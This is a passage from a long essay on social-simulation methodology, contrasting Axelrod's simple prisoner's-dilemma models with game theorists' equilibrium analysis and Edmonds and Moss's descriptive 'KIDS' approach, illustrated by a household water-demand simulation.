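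The condition affects which objections count. Omitting political parties is a fault in the prisoner's dilemma if the model is supposed to explain the history of the Senate, but not if it is supposed to show how reciprocity can start among strangers. KISS never applied to modellers who want to represent a particular case, so the condition also narrows the disagreement with Edmonds and Moss (2005), who recommend in *From KISS to KIDS* starting from the most direct description of the phenomenon.

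Some models have two purposes, and then the condition does not determine how much detail to include. Axelrod faced this problem when he worked with William Hamilton on the evolution of sex. Biologists had long wondered why most large animals and plants reproduce sexually, since only half of a sexual population bears offspring. Hamilton thought sex helped them resist parasites, which evolve quickly to match their hosts, by producing offspring that are not copies of either parent. The equations became too hard to solve with more than two or three genes, so Axelrod suggested a simulation. Hamilton wanted it to include features of human life, such as the dozen or so years before people become fertile. Axelrod wanted the simplest possible model but gave way, in what he calls their only significant disagreement.

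*Nature* and *Science* rejected the paper, and another journal accepted the fifth version in 1990. Axelrod suspects that the realistic details had obscured the logic, but he concedes that without them the reviewers would probably have said the theory did not cover humans. The rejections are poor evidence for either view, because the reviewers mainly complained that the results might not be robust. In hindsight, he wishes he had presented a minimal model first, to show that the mechanism could overcome the cost of sex, and then a detailed one, to show that it could do so in a species like ours. The journals did not allow enough pages for both.

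Axelrod took a similar approach to criticism of the prisoner's dilemma. At a United Nations conference in 1995, members of the warring groups in the former Yugoslavia asked him how a game between two equal players applied to a conflict with some fifteen sides, unequal power and widespread violations of accepted norms. Axelrod admits that no single model could capture all of this. He had been building separate models of unequal power, misunderstanding, norm enforcement and alliance formation, each simple enough to follow. This makes it easier to see what each complication does, but not what happens when they all occur together, as they did in Bosnia.

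### Growing a pattern

Joshua Epstein, a modeller then at the Brookings Institution, gave another reason for building agent-based models. In *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, Epstein (1999) argued that proving a pattern is an equilibrium may explain why it persists, but not how it came about. His motto was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence," and by growing a pattern he meant showing how agents with limited information, interacting locally, could produce it.

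By this standard, Axelrod's account of small groups of reciprocators entering a population of defectors comes closer to explaining cooperation than his proof that Tit for Tat can be stable, because it at least describes how a population could move from defection to cooperation.

Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, shortened the motto to "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." In logical notation, it says that for every pattern x,

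¬G(x) → ¬E(x),

where G(x) means that some set of rules for agents generates x, and E(x) means that someone has explained x. As the critical blog post *ABM fundamentalism* (2016) points out, this makes growing a pattern a necessary condition of every social explanation. A historian who traced a segregated neighbourhood to a law would not have explained it until somebody showed how agents' behaviour under the law produced the pattern. The earlier motto, which covers only how patterns form, is easier to defend.

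Neither motto implies that growing a pattern explains it. Epstein's example comes from a simulation of the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in Arizona until about 1300. If simulated households reached the real settlement sites by stumbling around backward and blindfolded, nobody would accept this as the reason the Anasazi settled there. Growing a pattern shows that the rules are sufficient to produce it, which makes them a candidate explanation. Other rules may also be sufficient, and researchers then need evidence about individual behaviour, perhaps from laboratory experiments, to choose between them. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein proposes having computers search for many sets of rules that grow the same pattern, so that researchers can see the alternatives.

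This gap affects Axelrod's theory. Two players who cooperate in every round may both be using Tit for Tat, but they would look the same if they were using GRIM or cooperating unconditionally. An observer could tell these strategies apart only by seeing what the players do after a defection.

A simulation can also be informative when it fails to reproduce a pattern. In the Anasazi simulation, rules based only on the environment reproduced the main turning points in the population, including a crash around 1300, but some households always remained, whereas the real valley emptied completely. Epstein infers that the valley could still have supported some people and that institutional or cultural reasons probably contributed to their leaving.

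Epstein's standard does not require simple rules. He admires Schelling's model for explaining so much with such simple rules, but he would use different rules in every setting if that were needed to fit the data, and he thinks the loss of generality is unimportant at this stage of the field. Axelrod simplifies largely to gain generality. Both want to show that agents' behaviour is sufficient to produce a pattern, but only Axelrod needs the same assumptions to work for many patterns.

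### What the simple game made possible

In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) argues that the prisoner's dilemma had by then shown the value of extreme simplicity. Its simplicity let theorists prove when cooperation can start and last. Both professionals and hobbyists could write strategies for the game, which made the tournaments possible, and the results prompted other researchers to look for reciprocity among people, nations and animals. He had earlier called the game the *E. coli* of the social sciences because it gave many disciplines a common object of study, much as the bacterium is a standard subject for biologists. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a discovery about *E. coli* is already a discovery about nature, while a theorem about the prisoner's dilemma applies to nature only where a real situation has the same structure.

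Because the game is so simple, researchers can study the same strategy by deduction and by simulation, sometimes with very different results. Axelrod's example is GRIM. Because GRIM never forgives a defection, nobody can gain by defecting against it once w reaches one-half with his payoffs, whereas Tit for Tat needs a w of two-thirds. Deduction shows that GRIM can sustain cooperation under less favourable conditions than any other strategy. But in the second tournament it came 52nd of the 62 entries and last among the 39 nice ones. Its threat could not deter opponents who did not know about it, and after a single defection the rest of the game usually went badly for both sides.

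Axelrod nevertheless calls simulation "a second-best technique" when deduction can reach the same result. His theorem about Tit for Tat holds for every combination of payoffs and every w, but a simulation covers only the values somebody has tried. Epstein points out that every run of a program is itself a strict deduction from its rules and starting values, including the number that starts its random sequence. But that deduction establishes only what happens in that run, so a sceptical reviewer can always ask about another value or another version of the model. Axelrod therefore wants modellers to agree on standard tests, such as halving and doubling every parameter. The economist John Miller has proposed searching instead for the most extreme values at which the result still holds.

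### A list of conditions

Other researchers spent two decades changing the assumptions in Axelrod's models. Hoffmann (2000) reviewed their work in *Twenty Years on*, sorting it by seven assumptions: how the model represents strategies, which strategies are present at the start, who meets whom, how strategies spread, the payoffs, the number of rounds, and the chance of error. He found that the results depended on these choices and that either cooperation or defection could evolve. But cooperation evolved under a wide variety of conditions, and conditionally cooperative strategies other than Tit for Tat could also support it.

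Hoffmann does not think this sensitivity discredits the work. Axelrod had asked under what conditions cooperation emerges, and each change that helped or hindered cooperation was part of the answer. Cooperation does better, for example, when players copy successful neighbours or can refuse to deal with defectors. It does worse when the mental effort of remembering and reciprocating reduces a player's payoff. It also does worse when each contest eliminates the loser, because Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent. Hoffmann considers this "comprehensive menu of the conditions of cooperation" the lasting product of the research. He gives Axelrod much of the credit for it, since the 1984 book had already discussed most of the assumptions that others later varied.

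This is probably the best defence of the simple models, because it does not depend on any one of them being right. Simplicity also helped researchers in practice, because with so few assumptions to keep track of, they could change one and compare the result with Axelrod's.

The conditions sometimes interact, however. Players need some memory to reciprocate, but if they can remember a whole short game, they may recognise the last round, and cooperation unravels. Errors set off retaliation between Tit for Tat players, but they can also protect a cooperative population, because unconditional cooperators then score differently from Tit for Tat players and can no longer drift in. In one set of simulations by Hoffmann and a colleague, this stopped the population from swinging between cooperation and defection. To predict whether common errors help or harm cooperation in a real setting, a researcher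 would therefore also need to establish which of the other conditions hold there. Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, objects that hardly any of the models in this tradition have been applicable empirically.

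## The game theorists' case: work out the equilibria before simulating

Most game theorists object to drawing general conclusions from a few simulation runs without first working out the game's equilibria. They have no objection to models as simple as Axelrod's, and many study the same game. Ken Binmore (1998) made the case for working out the equilibria first in a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*. He called Axelrod's neglect of theory "almost criminal", but credited him with directing game theorists to a question they had not settled.

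### The folk theorem

Game theorists had known since the early 1950s that self-interested players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. Several proved it at about the same time, as part of a more general result called the folk theorem. Under this theorem, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs that some pattern of moves would produce, as long as w is large enough and neither player gets less than mutual defection would give.

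Suppose two players settle on a pattern of moves, and each will defect forever if the other departs from it. The totals below use Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9.

| Pattern | Row player's total | Column player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Both cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even rounds | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Both cooperate in odd rounds; only the column player cooperates in even rounds | 39.5 | 15.8 |
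| Both always defect | 10 | 10 |

All four patterns are equilibria. In the first three, a player who defects in the opening round gets 5 points once and 1 point a round from then on, for a total of 14. Either player would get more by keeping to the pattern. The third pattern is the least obvious equilibrium, because the row player exploits the column player in every second round. If the column player refused to cooperate in the second round, it would earn 10 points from then on, compared with 14.2 for keeping to the pattern. The threat behind each pattern is credible because mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so neither player gains by abandoning the punishment alone.

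About thirty years before Axelrod, the folk theorem had therefore answered Hobbes by showing that cooperation is possible without a central authority. But the theorem also allows mutual defection and one-sided exploitation, so it cannot explain why a population would end up cooperating. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. Binmore thinks Axelrod's real contribution, which had nothing to do with Tit for Tat, was showing them that evolution might solve it. He says evolutionary models have since become the standard approach.

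### Which equilibrium the simulation selected

One run that ends in cooperation is weak evidence about which equilibrium evolution selects, because another starting population might have led to a different equilibrium. It also matters whether the simulated game had the equilibria the researcher assumed.

The economist John Nachbar pointed out in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989) that Axelrod had simulated a finite game. Axelrod's ecological simulation reused the scores from the second tournament, in which the entrants did not know how long a game would last but every game had a fixed last round. If the starting population had included every possible strategy, backward induction would have applied and the survivors would have defected throughout. Cooperation lasted because nobody had submitted a program that took advantage of the last round.

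A small change to Tit for Tat shows what was missing. Suppose a program plays Tit for Tat but always defects in round 308, the last round of the longest of the five games, when nobody can retaliate. Against a nice program it gains 2 points in that one game, so it averages 453.4 points over the five, while the nice programs average 453 with one another. It would displace them, but very slowly at first. Starting from 1 percent of the population, it would reach only about 2.4 percent after 1,000 generations. Once it had taken over, a program that defected from round 307 could displace it.

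Nachbar ran new simulations that kept the equilibria of the finite game. Defectors eventually exploited and eliminated the cooperators, but partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first. A researcher who stopped such a simulation early could easily mistake a slow decline for a stable outcome. But Nachbar's games were much shorter than Axelrod's. Hoffmann reports that they lasted two or six rounds and that the players could remember the whole game.

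Binmore accepts Nachbar's point but does not think it overturns Axelrod's result, since none of the 63 programs exploited the end of the game. The economist Bruce Linster reran the simulation with an infinitely repeated game and got similar results. A mixture of strategies survived, and Tit for Tat was the most common, with a little more than one-sixth of the population. This was about ten times its starting share, but far from the universal success popular accounts describe. Reciprocity in general did much better. According to Hoffmann, reciprocating cooperators made up about 75 percent of the population after 1,000 generations in Axelrod's own run.

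Linster also varied the 63 programs' starting shares. Tit for Tat ended up the most common strategy from only about a quarter of the starting points. Binmore contrasts this with Axelrod's six variants, of which Tit for Tat won five. The comparison is not quite fair, because Axelrod's variants were recalculated tournaments, not evolutionary runs. But Linster's figure is more relevant to equilibrium selection. It shows that Tit for Tat's lead depended a good deal on giving every program the same initial share.

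### Every strategy of a certain size

Varying the shares still leaves the choice of programs to the people who entered the tournament. Linster (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, avoided this by starting with every strategy that a very small finite automaton could play. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit for Tat and GRIM each need two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

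Twenty-six strategies need at most two states. Two of them, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, need only one. A machine that starts in the cooperative state can leave it in three ways: after the opponent cooperates, after the opponent defects, or after either. The second state can respond to the opponent's two moves in four ways, which makes 12 machines. Another 12 start by defecting.

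From many different starting points, this population settled into a mixture that was more than half GRIM. Binmore takes this as evidence that successful strategies need not be forgiving. Axelrod replies that Linster's population was full of strategies that GRIM exploits because they keep trying to cooperate however often the opponent punishes them. One of the 26, for example, defects in the first round and always cooperates after that. Tit for Tat punishes it once and then cooperates with it, while GRIM collects 5 points a round from it for the rest of the game.

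Including every small machine removes the bias of human entrants, but it gives equal weight to strategies that hardly anyone would use. GRIM was the worst of the nice entries against programs that people had written, but the most successful strategy against a complete list of small machines. There is no special reason to treat either population as representative of the opponents that people or animals meet. GRIM's success also seems to depend on how new strategies arise. Hoffmann reports that when the economist John Miller let automata evolve, triggers like GRIM's made up only about 3 percent of the final behaviour.

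### Strategies that open by defecting

Binmore's most serious objection concerns niceness, the property with the best support in the tournaments. Axelrod's genetic algorithm sometimes produced strategies that defected first and did better than Tit for Tat, but Axelrod expected them to decline once they had eliminated the opponents they exploited. Daniel Probst later ran many more simulations for much longer, without limits on complexity that affected the result. According to Binmore, Probst found that Tit for Tat and similar strategies did well at first, but strategies that open by defecting prevailed in the long run.

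The simplest of these strategies, TAT-FOR-TIT, defects until its opponent also defects, then cooperates until its opponent defects again, then goes back to defecting. It therefore repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Biologists call this rule Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", though Pavlov usually begins by cooperating. Two TAT-FOR-TIT players both defect in the first round, earn 1 point each, and then cooperate forever. The opening defection tests the opponent, since each player would have kept exploiting one who did not defect.

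When TAT-FOR-TIT meets Tit for Tat, they repeat the same three rounds indefinitely.

| Round | Tit for Tat | TAT-FOR-TIT | Points for Tit for Tat | Points for TAT-FOR-TIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |

Tit for Tat and TAT-FOR-TIT each average 2 points a round against the other and about 3 against their own kind. Either strategy does badly when only a few players use it in a population of the other. In long games, whichever strategy starts with more than half the population takes over. With w at 0.9, the early rounds count for more, and Tit for Tat needs about 54 percent of the population to take over.

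An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Binmore uses the idea to explain where Axelrod's reasoning fails. Constant defectors do decline after eliminating the unconditional cooperators they exploit, because they earn only 1 point a round from one another. TAT-FOR-TIT players also exploit unconditional cooperators, but once these are gone, they cooperate with one another and still earn 3 points a round.

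This argument also has a weakness, because Binmore's example leaves out constant defectors. Against one of them, TAT-FOR-TIT alternates between defecting and cooperating, so the defector alternately earns 1 and 5 points. Its average of 3 points matches what TAT-FOR-TIT earns against itself. Defectors also do better than TAT-FOR-TIT against other defectors, so with Axelrod's payoffs they can invade a population of TAT-FOR-TIT. If the temptation payoff were 4 points instead of 5, they would average only 2.5 and could not invade in a long game.

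Theorists also disagree about how secure TAT-FOR-TIT is. Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, showed that a population of only TAT-FOR-TIT is viable under a modified definition of evolutionary stability. Probst (1999), in *Evolution, Automata and Repeated Games*, proposed a stricter definition and found that nothing in the repeated prisoner's dilemma satisfied it. He took this as a sign that the earlier definition had missed an instability.

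Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu responded to the claims for Pavlov in 1995, in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Pavlov's main attraction was that it recovers from mistakes. If one of two cooperating Pavlov players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Two Tit for Tat players would keep retaliating in turn. Wu and Axelrod added Pavlov and a few other strategies to the 63 programs and introduced errors. Versions of Tit for Tat that were more generous, or that accepted punishment for their own mistakes, coped well with the errors, but Pavlov was not robust.

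Binmore was not persuaded. Adding a few strategies to one starting population showed only that the population remained outside the basin of attraction of an equilibrium containing TAT-FOR-TIT. It did not show that the basin was small or that real populations start outside it. Binmore's own example is open to the same objection, because the existence of a basin does not show that real populations start inside it.

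The dispute matters for explaining how cooperation emerges, because a strategy can be important without lasting. In *Invasion dynamics of the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Sigmund and Nowak (1995) derived results for finite games mathematically and concluded that Tit for Tat's role in the evolution of cooperation is "essential, but transient". Binmore raises a related problem with Axelrod's account of the First World War trench truces. The soldiers began by shooting at each other, so explaining the truces with a strategy that starts by cooperating assumes part of what needs explaining.

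### No strategy is finally secure

In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that when w is high enough, no pure strategy (one that never chooses at random) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An evolutionarily stable strategy must do better than any sufficiently rare newcomer. Axelrod's collective stability requires only that a lone newcomer do no better than the established players, so Tit for Tat can be collectively stable without being evolutionarily stable.

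Combinations of newcomers can succeed where a single one would fail. Suppose mutation keeps adding a few players to a Tit for Tat population who use Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent. With w at 0.9, Tit for Tat scores only 23.7 points against them, because the two sides take turns defecting. Tit for Two Tats does not retaliate against the first defection and scores 27. The two strategies score the same against everyone else in the population, so Tit for Two Tats gradually replaces Tit for Tat. Players who defect every other round can then exploit Tit for Two Tats, as Tester did in the second tournament.

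García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a more general problem, which they call an indirect invasion. A new strategy that scores the same as the established ones can spread by drift and allow another strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. In a Tit for Tat population, for example, unconditional cooperators can spread this way and allow defectors to invade. When w is 0.9, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population.

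Indirect invasions can also lead from defection to cooperation. Among constant defectors, Suspicious Tit for Tat always defects too, so it can spread by random drift. A second newcomer, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent, loses points against constant defectors but establishes lasting cooperation with Suspicious Tit for Tat. With the same payoffs and w, this newcomer can invade once Suspicious Tit for Tat makes up about a tenth of the population.

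García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that with enough repetition every equilibrium has such a way out. They also tested the theory with simulations in which the automata could have any number of states. Mutations added or removed states and changed how the automata moved between them, so evolution could eventually reach any finite automaton. The populations started with constant defectors and then moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80 percent of the moves out of an equilibrium in populations of more than 500, and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000.

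This result is stronger than anything simulations alone could establish, because it covers strategies nobody has thought of. Greater intelligence would not protect a strategy either. But the proof does not imply that cooperation is rare, since a population that keeps moving between equilibria might spend most of its time cooperating or most of it defecting. García and van Veelen argue that the share of time spent cooperating depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated they are.

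The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak gave Axelrod more support. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), they agreed that part of his evolutionary account was wrong and that a great many strategies are stable in a weaker sense. But these strategies differ in how large a share of the population they need to resist invaders. Bendor and Swistak proved that strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share, and that constant defection is the least robust.

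When w is 0.9, Tit for Tat needs only one-seventeenth of the population to overcome constant defectors, so the defectors need more than sixteen-seventeenths to resist it. As w approaches 1, the share they need approaches the whole population. Against TAT-FOR-TIT, Tit for Tat needs slightly more than half. Bendor and Swistak's theorem thus supports Axelrod's claim that reciprocity has an advantage, though it does not single out Tit for Tat. It also gives a reason to expect cooperation in many different settings, which a count of successful simulations could not provide.

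### What three decades of simulation had missed

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computational scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that the game had basic properties that almost everyone had overlooked. They studied players who remember only the previous round. Such a player's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after both cooperated, p₂ after only the player did, p₃ after only the opponent did, and p₄ after neither did. Tit for Tat's probabilities are 1, 0, 1, 0.

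Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds in a long game that end in each of these four ways. The player cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of the rounds. The strategy makes the player cooperate in a share p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ of the rounds that follow. In a long game these are almost exactly the same rounds, so the two shares must be equal. Whatever the opponent does,

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

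The player can choose the probabilities so that this equation fixes the opponent's score. With probabilities of 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, multiplying the equation by −3 gives

v₁ + 3v₂ − 2v₃ − v₄ = 0.

The opponent's payoffs in the four cases are 3, 5, 0 and 1, and subtracting 2 from each gives 1, 3, −2 and −1. The equation therefore means that the opponent averages 2 points a round, whether they always cooperate or always defect. A player can set the opponent's average anywhere between 1 and 3 in this way, but cannot set their own average.

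Press and Dyson derived these results by showing that the player can force a determinant, a number calculated from a square table of other numbers, to be zero. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. Some are extortionate. For example, with cooperation probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, a player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times the opponent's gain. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns the opponent about 1.91 points a round and the extortionist about 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both get 1.

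An opponent who only tries to increase their own score will therefore give in. One who understands the extortion may refuse and accept a loss, hoping for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. They also proved that a longer memory does not help against a player who remembers only one round. Tit for Tat is itself a zero-determinant strategy, the fair one that gives both players the same average score.

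These strategies had been present in the game all along, and both algebra and a computer helped find them. Press and Dyson recounted the discovery in an online discussion of their paper. Press was searching by computer for stable strategies, and the program kept crashing at different points. He eventually noticed that all these points lay on a plane. The program relied on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, and at these points it did not. Press showed the problem to Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later. Algebra had also produced part of the result earlier, as the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak said in the same discussion that they had already known of strategies that fix an opponent's score.

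Sigmund and Nowak also pointed out that success against one opponent is different from success in a population. As extortionists spread, they meet one another more often. If each must gain three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything, so both get the payoff for mutual defection. Extortion can help to start cooperation among defectors, but García and van Veelen note that it is never a stable outcome of evolution. That does not settle how extortionists rank in a tournament. The discovery of extortion strategies is therefore stronger evidence that simulators did not fully understand the simple game than that evolution favours exploitation.

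### Where the equations run out

Axelrod also prefers a proof when one is available, but points out that mathematical models of evolution quickly become intractable once mutation is possible. They also quickly become intractable when each agent's experience depends on whom it happens to meet.

Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014) develop this argument in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*. The standard equations describe an infinite population with a fixed set of strategies. Mathematicians can also handle finite populations if mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. Real populations do not work like this. In a typical population of ten million bacteria, many beneficial mutations compete at once, even though bacteria mutate very slowly. The new strategies that can appear also depend on those already present, which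 the equations cannot represent.

Adami and colleagues use the example of three competing strains of bacteria. One makes a toxin and is resistant to it, another is only resistant, and the third neither makes the toxin nor resists it. Each can displace one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some payoffs, the standard equations predict that the population will move further and further from the mix at which all three strains do equally well. In their simulation, agents chose among the three roles at random, with probabilities that could evolve, and those probabilities moved towards that mix instead. The equations gave the correct mix, but no general theory could predict whether such agents would approach it.

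Even Press and Dyson turned to numerical experiments when they could not prove that an opponent who improves in small steps will always end up cooperating fully with an extortionist. They tried many different paths, and every one ended that way.

Adami and colleagues still consider mathematics crucial for checking simulations, and Binmore has used simulations himself. With John Gale and Larry Samuelson, he studied how behaviour evolves in the ultimatum game. They first analysed on paper a version with only two possible offers and found that the outcome depended on the starting point. Small disturbances could also divert the process or slow it down enormously. For the full game, Binmore reports, they ran half a million simulations and had to increase the precision of their calculations from ten decimal places to fifteen.

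## The case for starting from a detailed description

The game theorists accepted Axelrod's game, with its two players and two moves, but disagreed with him about how to analyse it. In *From KISS to KIDS*, Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss, of the Centre for Policy Modelling in Manchester, proposed that a modeller who wants to understand a real social process should start from a detailed description rather than from anything so simple. They called this approach KIDS, for "keep it descriptive, stupid".

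A KIDS modeller begins with the model that corresponds most directly to the thing under study, using the widest possible range of evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion. The modeller simplifies it later, and only where the evidence and the model's behaviour justify doing so. A KISS modeller begins with the simplest possible model and adds to it only when forced to. The two could end up with the same model, but they have to justify different choices. For example, a KIDS modeller of household water use who has heard that neighbours influence one another needs a reason to leave that influence out, whereas a KISS modeller needs a reason to include it.

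### Why not start simple?

Edmonds and Moss argue that a modeller who starts simple may never find the missing factor. This can happen when two factors matter only in combination, as repetition and memory do in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a modeller starts with a single round and looks for something that would make cooperation possible. Adding memory alone changes nothing because the players have no earlier round to remember, and adding repetition alone changes nothing because players can't respond to a defection they don't remember. A modeller who tried one addition at a time would discard both. Someone who started with both, because real acquaintances meet repeatedly and remember each other, would see cooperation disappear when either was removed.

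Starting with a detailed model and removing factors can also mislead. If two factors are each enough to produce a result, removing either one leaves the result unchanged, and the modeller may decide that neither matters. Households might save water in a drought because officials ask them to or because their neighbours are saving it, and the modeller would have to remove both influences to discover that either was enough. KIDS still has an advantage, because the modeller can use the evidence to choose which factors to try, whereas a KISS modeller has to think of them.

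Computers have also removed one old reason for keeping models simple. Scientists once needed equations they could solve by hand, but a simulation can include thousands of agents with different traits and memories. This does not answer Axelrod's main argument for KISS, which is that the people who read the results have limited memory and attention.

Edmonds and Moss also deny that a simpler model is more likely to be true. Shalizi takes a similar view in another notebook entry, *Occam's Razor* (2016), where he accepts that nearly everyone prefers simpler theories but doubts that the preference has much to recommend it. *Is simplicity truth indicative*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a mathematical argument for the opposite view. If exactly one of an infinite list of hypotheses is true, their probabilities must add up to 1, so at most a hundred of them can have a probability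 of 1 percent or more. Only a finite number of hypotheses can be written in any given length, so very long ones must on the whole be improbable. But the argument does not show where the decline begins. The first million hypotheses could all be equally probable without contradicting it, so it gives little reason to prefer a model with four rules to one with twelve.

Another commenter in the same discussion points out that any explanation has countless versions with an extra detail that is hard to check, and recommends keeping the plain version until evidence supports one of the details. This is sensible when the plain version leaves the detail open, but omitting a detail from a simulation usually means making an assumption about it. A model of water use that leaves out neighbours sets their influence to zero, which is as definite an assumption as setting it to one-half. A model that allows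 any amount of influence, including none, has more parts but requires the modeller to assume less.

### A model of household water use

Edmonds and Moss illustrate KIDS with a model of household water demand. Olivier Barthélémy, who worked on the model with them, describes a later version in *Scenarios of Water Demand Forecast*. Water companies in England and Wales have to forecast demand, and mistakes can be expensive. Kielder, England's largest reservoir, was built in response to forecasts of rising demand that proved wrong. Statistical equations linking demand to the weather also had a poor record. Barthélémy cites a 1996 study by Herrington, in which the equations that best fitted 1960 to 1980 predicted the 1980s badly. Herrington found that in general, "the better the original forecasting, the worse the prediction".

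Barthélémy suspected that the equations failed because they left out how people behave and influence one another. In the simulation, each agent is a household on a grid. Each household has a set of appliances, and the model specifies how many times a month it uses each one and how much water each use takes. Thirty showers of 50 litres, for example, add 1,500 litres to the month's demand. The model's main output is the total demand from all households and appliances.

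The program begins each month by calculating soil moisture from temperature, rainfall and sunshine. If a drought lasts into a second month, a "policy agent" representing the water authorities and the national media broadcasts a recommendation to every household. The agent calculates the recommended frequency of use and volume per use by multiplying the usual figures by the square root of the proportion of moisture left in the soil. If that proportion is 64 percent, both figures fall to 80 percent of their usual level, and the recommended consumption falls to 64 percent.

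Each household then chooses among the actions it remembers, the actions it can see its neighbours taking and the policy agent's recommendation. It rates them with "endorsements", subjective labels ranked by importance, and adopts the action with the highest rating. Households differ in whose example they value most. In one illustration, 55 percent are influenced mainly by their own past behaviour, 35 percent by their neighbours and the rest by the policy agent. Households gradually forget old actions but remember important ones for longer. They also replace appliances that break, or about every five years on average, and new products such as power showers become available on set dates.

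The evidence behind these rules varies a good deal.

| Part of the model | Basis for it |
|---|---|
| Households give different weight to official appeals | In the 1995 drought people cut their use when asked, but some stopped saving when they learned that the authorities had not followed the proper procedures |
| Households can see some of their neighbours' water use but not all of it | A sprinkler leaves wet grass and pavement, while a shower leaves nothing for neighbours to see |
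| Households rate an action partly by its source | Research in social psychology on people's tendency to agree with those they like and respect |
| How often households use each appliance, and how much water it takes | Data from organisations taking part in the project |
| Weather | Records from Lancing in Sussex for 1980 to 1997, then a projection of climate change |
| Households see only others in the same row or column of the grid | None, as Barthélémy acknowledges |

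The 1995 drought illustrates what KIDS modellers gain from anecdotes. A modeller who started with prices and rainfall would have had little reason to ask whether people considered an appeal legitimate. The last row shows that even a modeller committed to description has to invent something, since nobody knew which neighbours a real household watches.

Barthélémy ran the model ten times for each of four scenarios that the Environment Agency, a government regulator, had written for future water demand. Over the whole period, average demand fell by about 50 percent in a scenario with heavy investment in clean technology, by about 20 percent in one dominated by world markets, and by 33 and 38 percent in the other two. Technological change accounted for most of the decline. However, 25 points of the 38 percent fall came between 1980 and 1982, which looks more like the model adjusting from its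 starting values than an effect of the scenario.

### What a simpler model would have missed

Social influence should show up in households' total demand as well as in their individual behaviour. Suppose 100 households vary their water use independently, apart from their shared response to the weather. Their independent variations mostly cancel out, so their average use fluctuates a tenth as much as a single household's. If the households copy one another enough to produce a correlation of 0.2 between any two, the average fluctuates 46 percent as much. A model without copying would therefore seriously underestimate the swings in demand that a water company has to prepare for.

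Moss and Edmonds (2005), in *Sociology and simulation*, look for two features in such totals: leptokurtosis, where very small and very large changes are more common than in a normal distribution, and clustered volatility, where large changes tend to come close together. Both are common in real social data, and Moss and Edmonds report that they also appear in models whose agents influence one another as individuals and keep to their habits until something disturbs them enough. The modeller can then check the agents' rules against people's accounts of their own behaviour, and separately check the model's totals against statistics. A model with highly abstract agents usually allows only the second check.

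These statistical features are good evidence for social influence but not for the other details. In 2000 Rama Cont and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud produced the same kind of extreme changes with a very simple stock market model, in which traders joined random groups and everyone in a group bought or sold together. A KISS modeller who thought of copying could have added it without modelling soil moisture or power showers.

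Barthélémy's own statistical test was also easy to pass. Changes in demand were not normally distributed in either the simulation or the real data, but many incorrect models would produce the same result. By Barthélémy's figures, only three of the 40 runs had longer tails than a normal distribution. Barthélémy did not compare the level of demand with the Environment Agency's forecasts, partly because the model kept the population constant.

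Because technology was important in the results, a modeller following KIDS could try simplifying the model by removing the neighbours and seeing whether demand still fell by the same amount. If it did, a short calculation based on how quickly people replace their appliances might be enough to explain the long-term decline, and the neighbours would be needed only to explain sudden swings.

### The costs of detail

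A detailed model can behave in ways that its author cannot explain. In one of Barthélémy's runs, demand rose in 1998 and dropped in 2006, though nothing in the weather caused either change. In another, it jumped up and down until 1991 because households were copying each other in a cycle that ended only when power showers appeared. Barthélémy acknowledges that this rapid variation could come from a flaw in the model. When so many rules interact, it is hard to tell a flaw from a real finding, which is the difficulty KISS was supposed to avoid.

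Edmonds (2010), in *Bootstrapping Knowledge About Social Phenomena Using Simulation Models*, concedes much of this. Nobody can fully understand even the simplest simulations, and there is no practical way to check systematically that a program does what its author intended. The only real solution is for someone else to rebuild the model, which is extremely difficult and slow even when the model is relatively simple. Modellers also have to decide how their agents learn and make decisions, often with no idea whether real people do the same. These problems presumably get worse as a model gains more rules.

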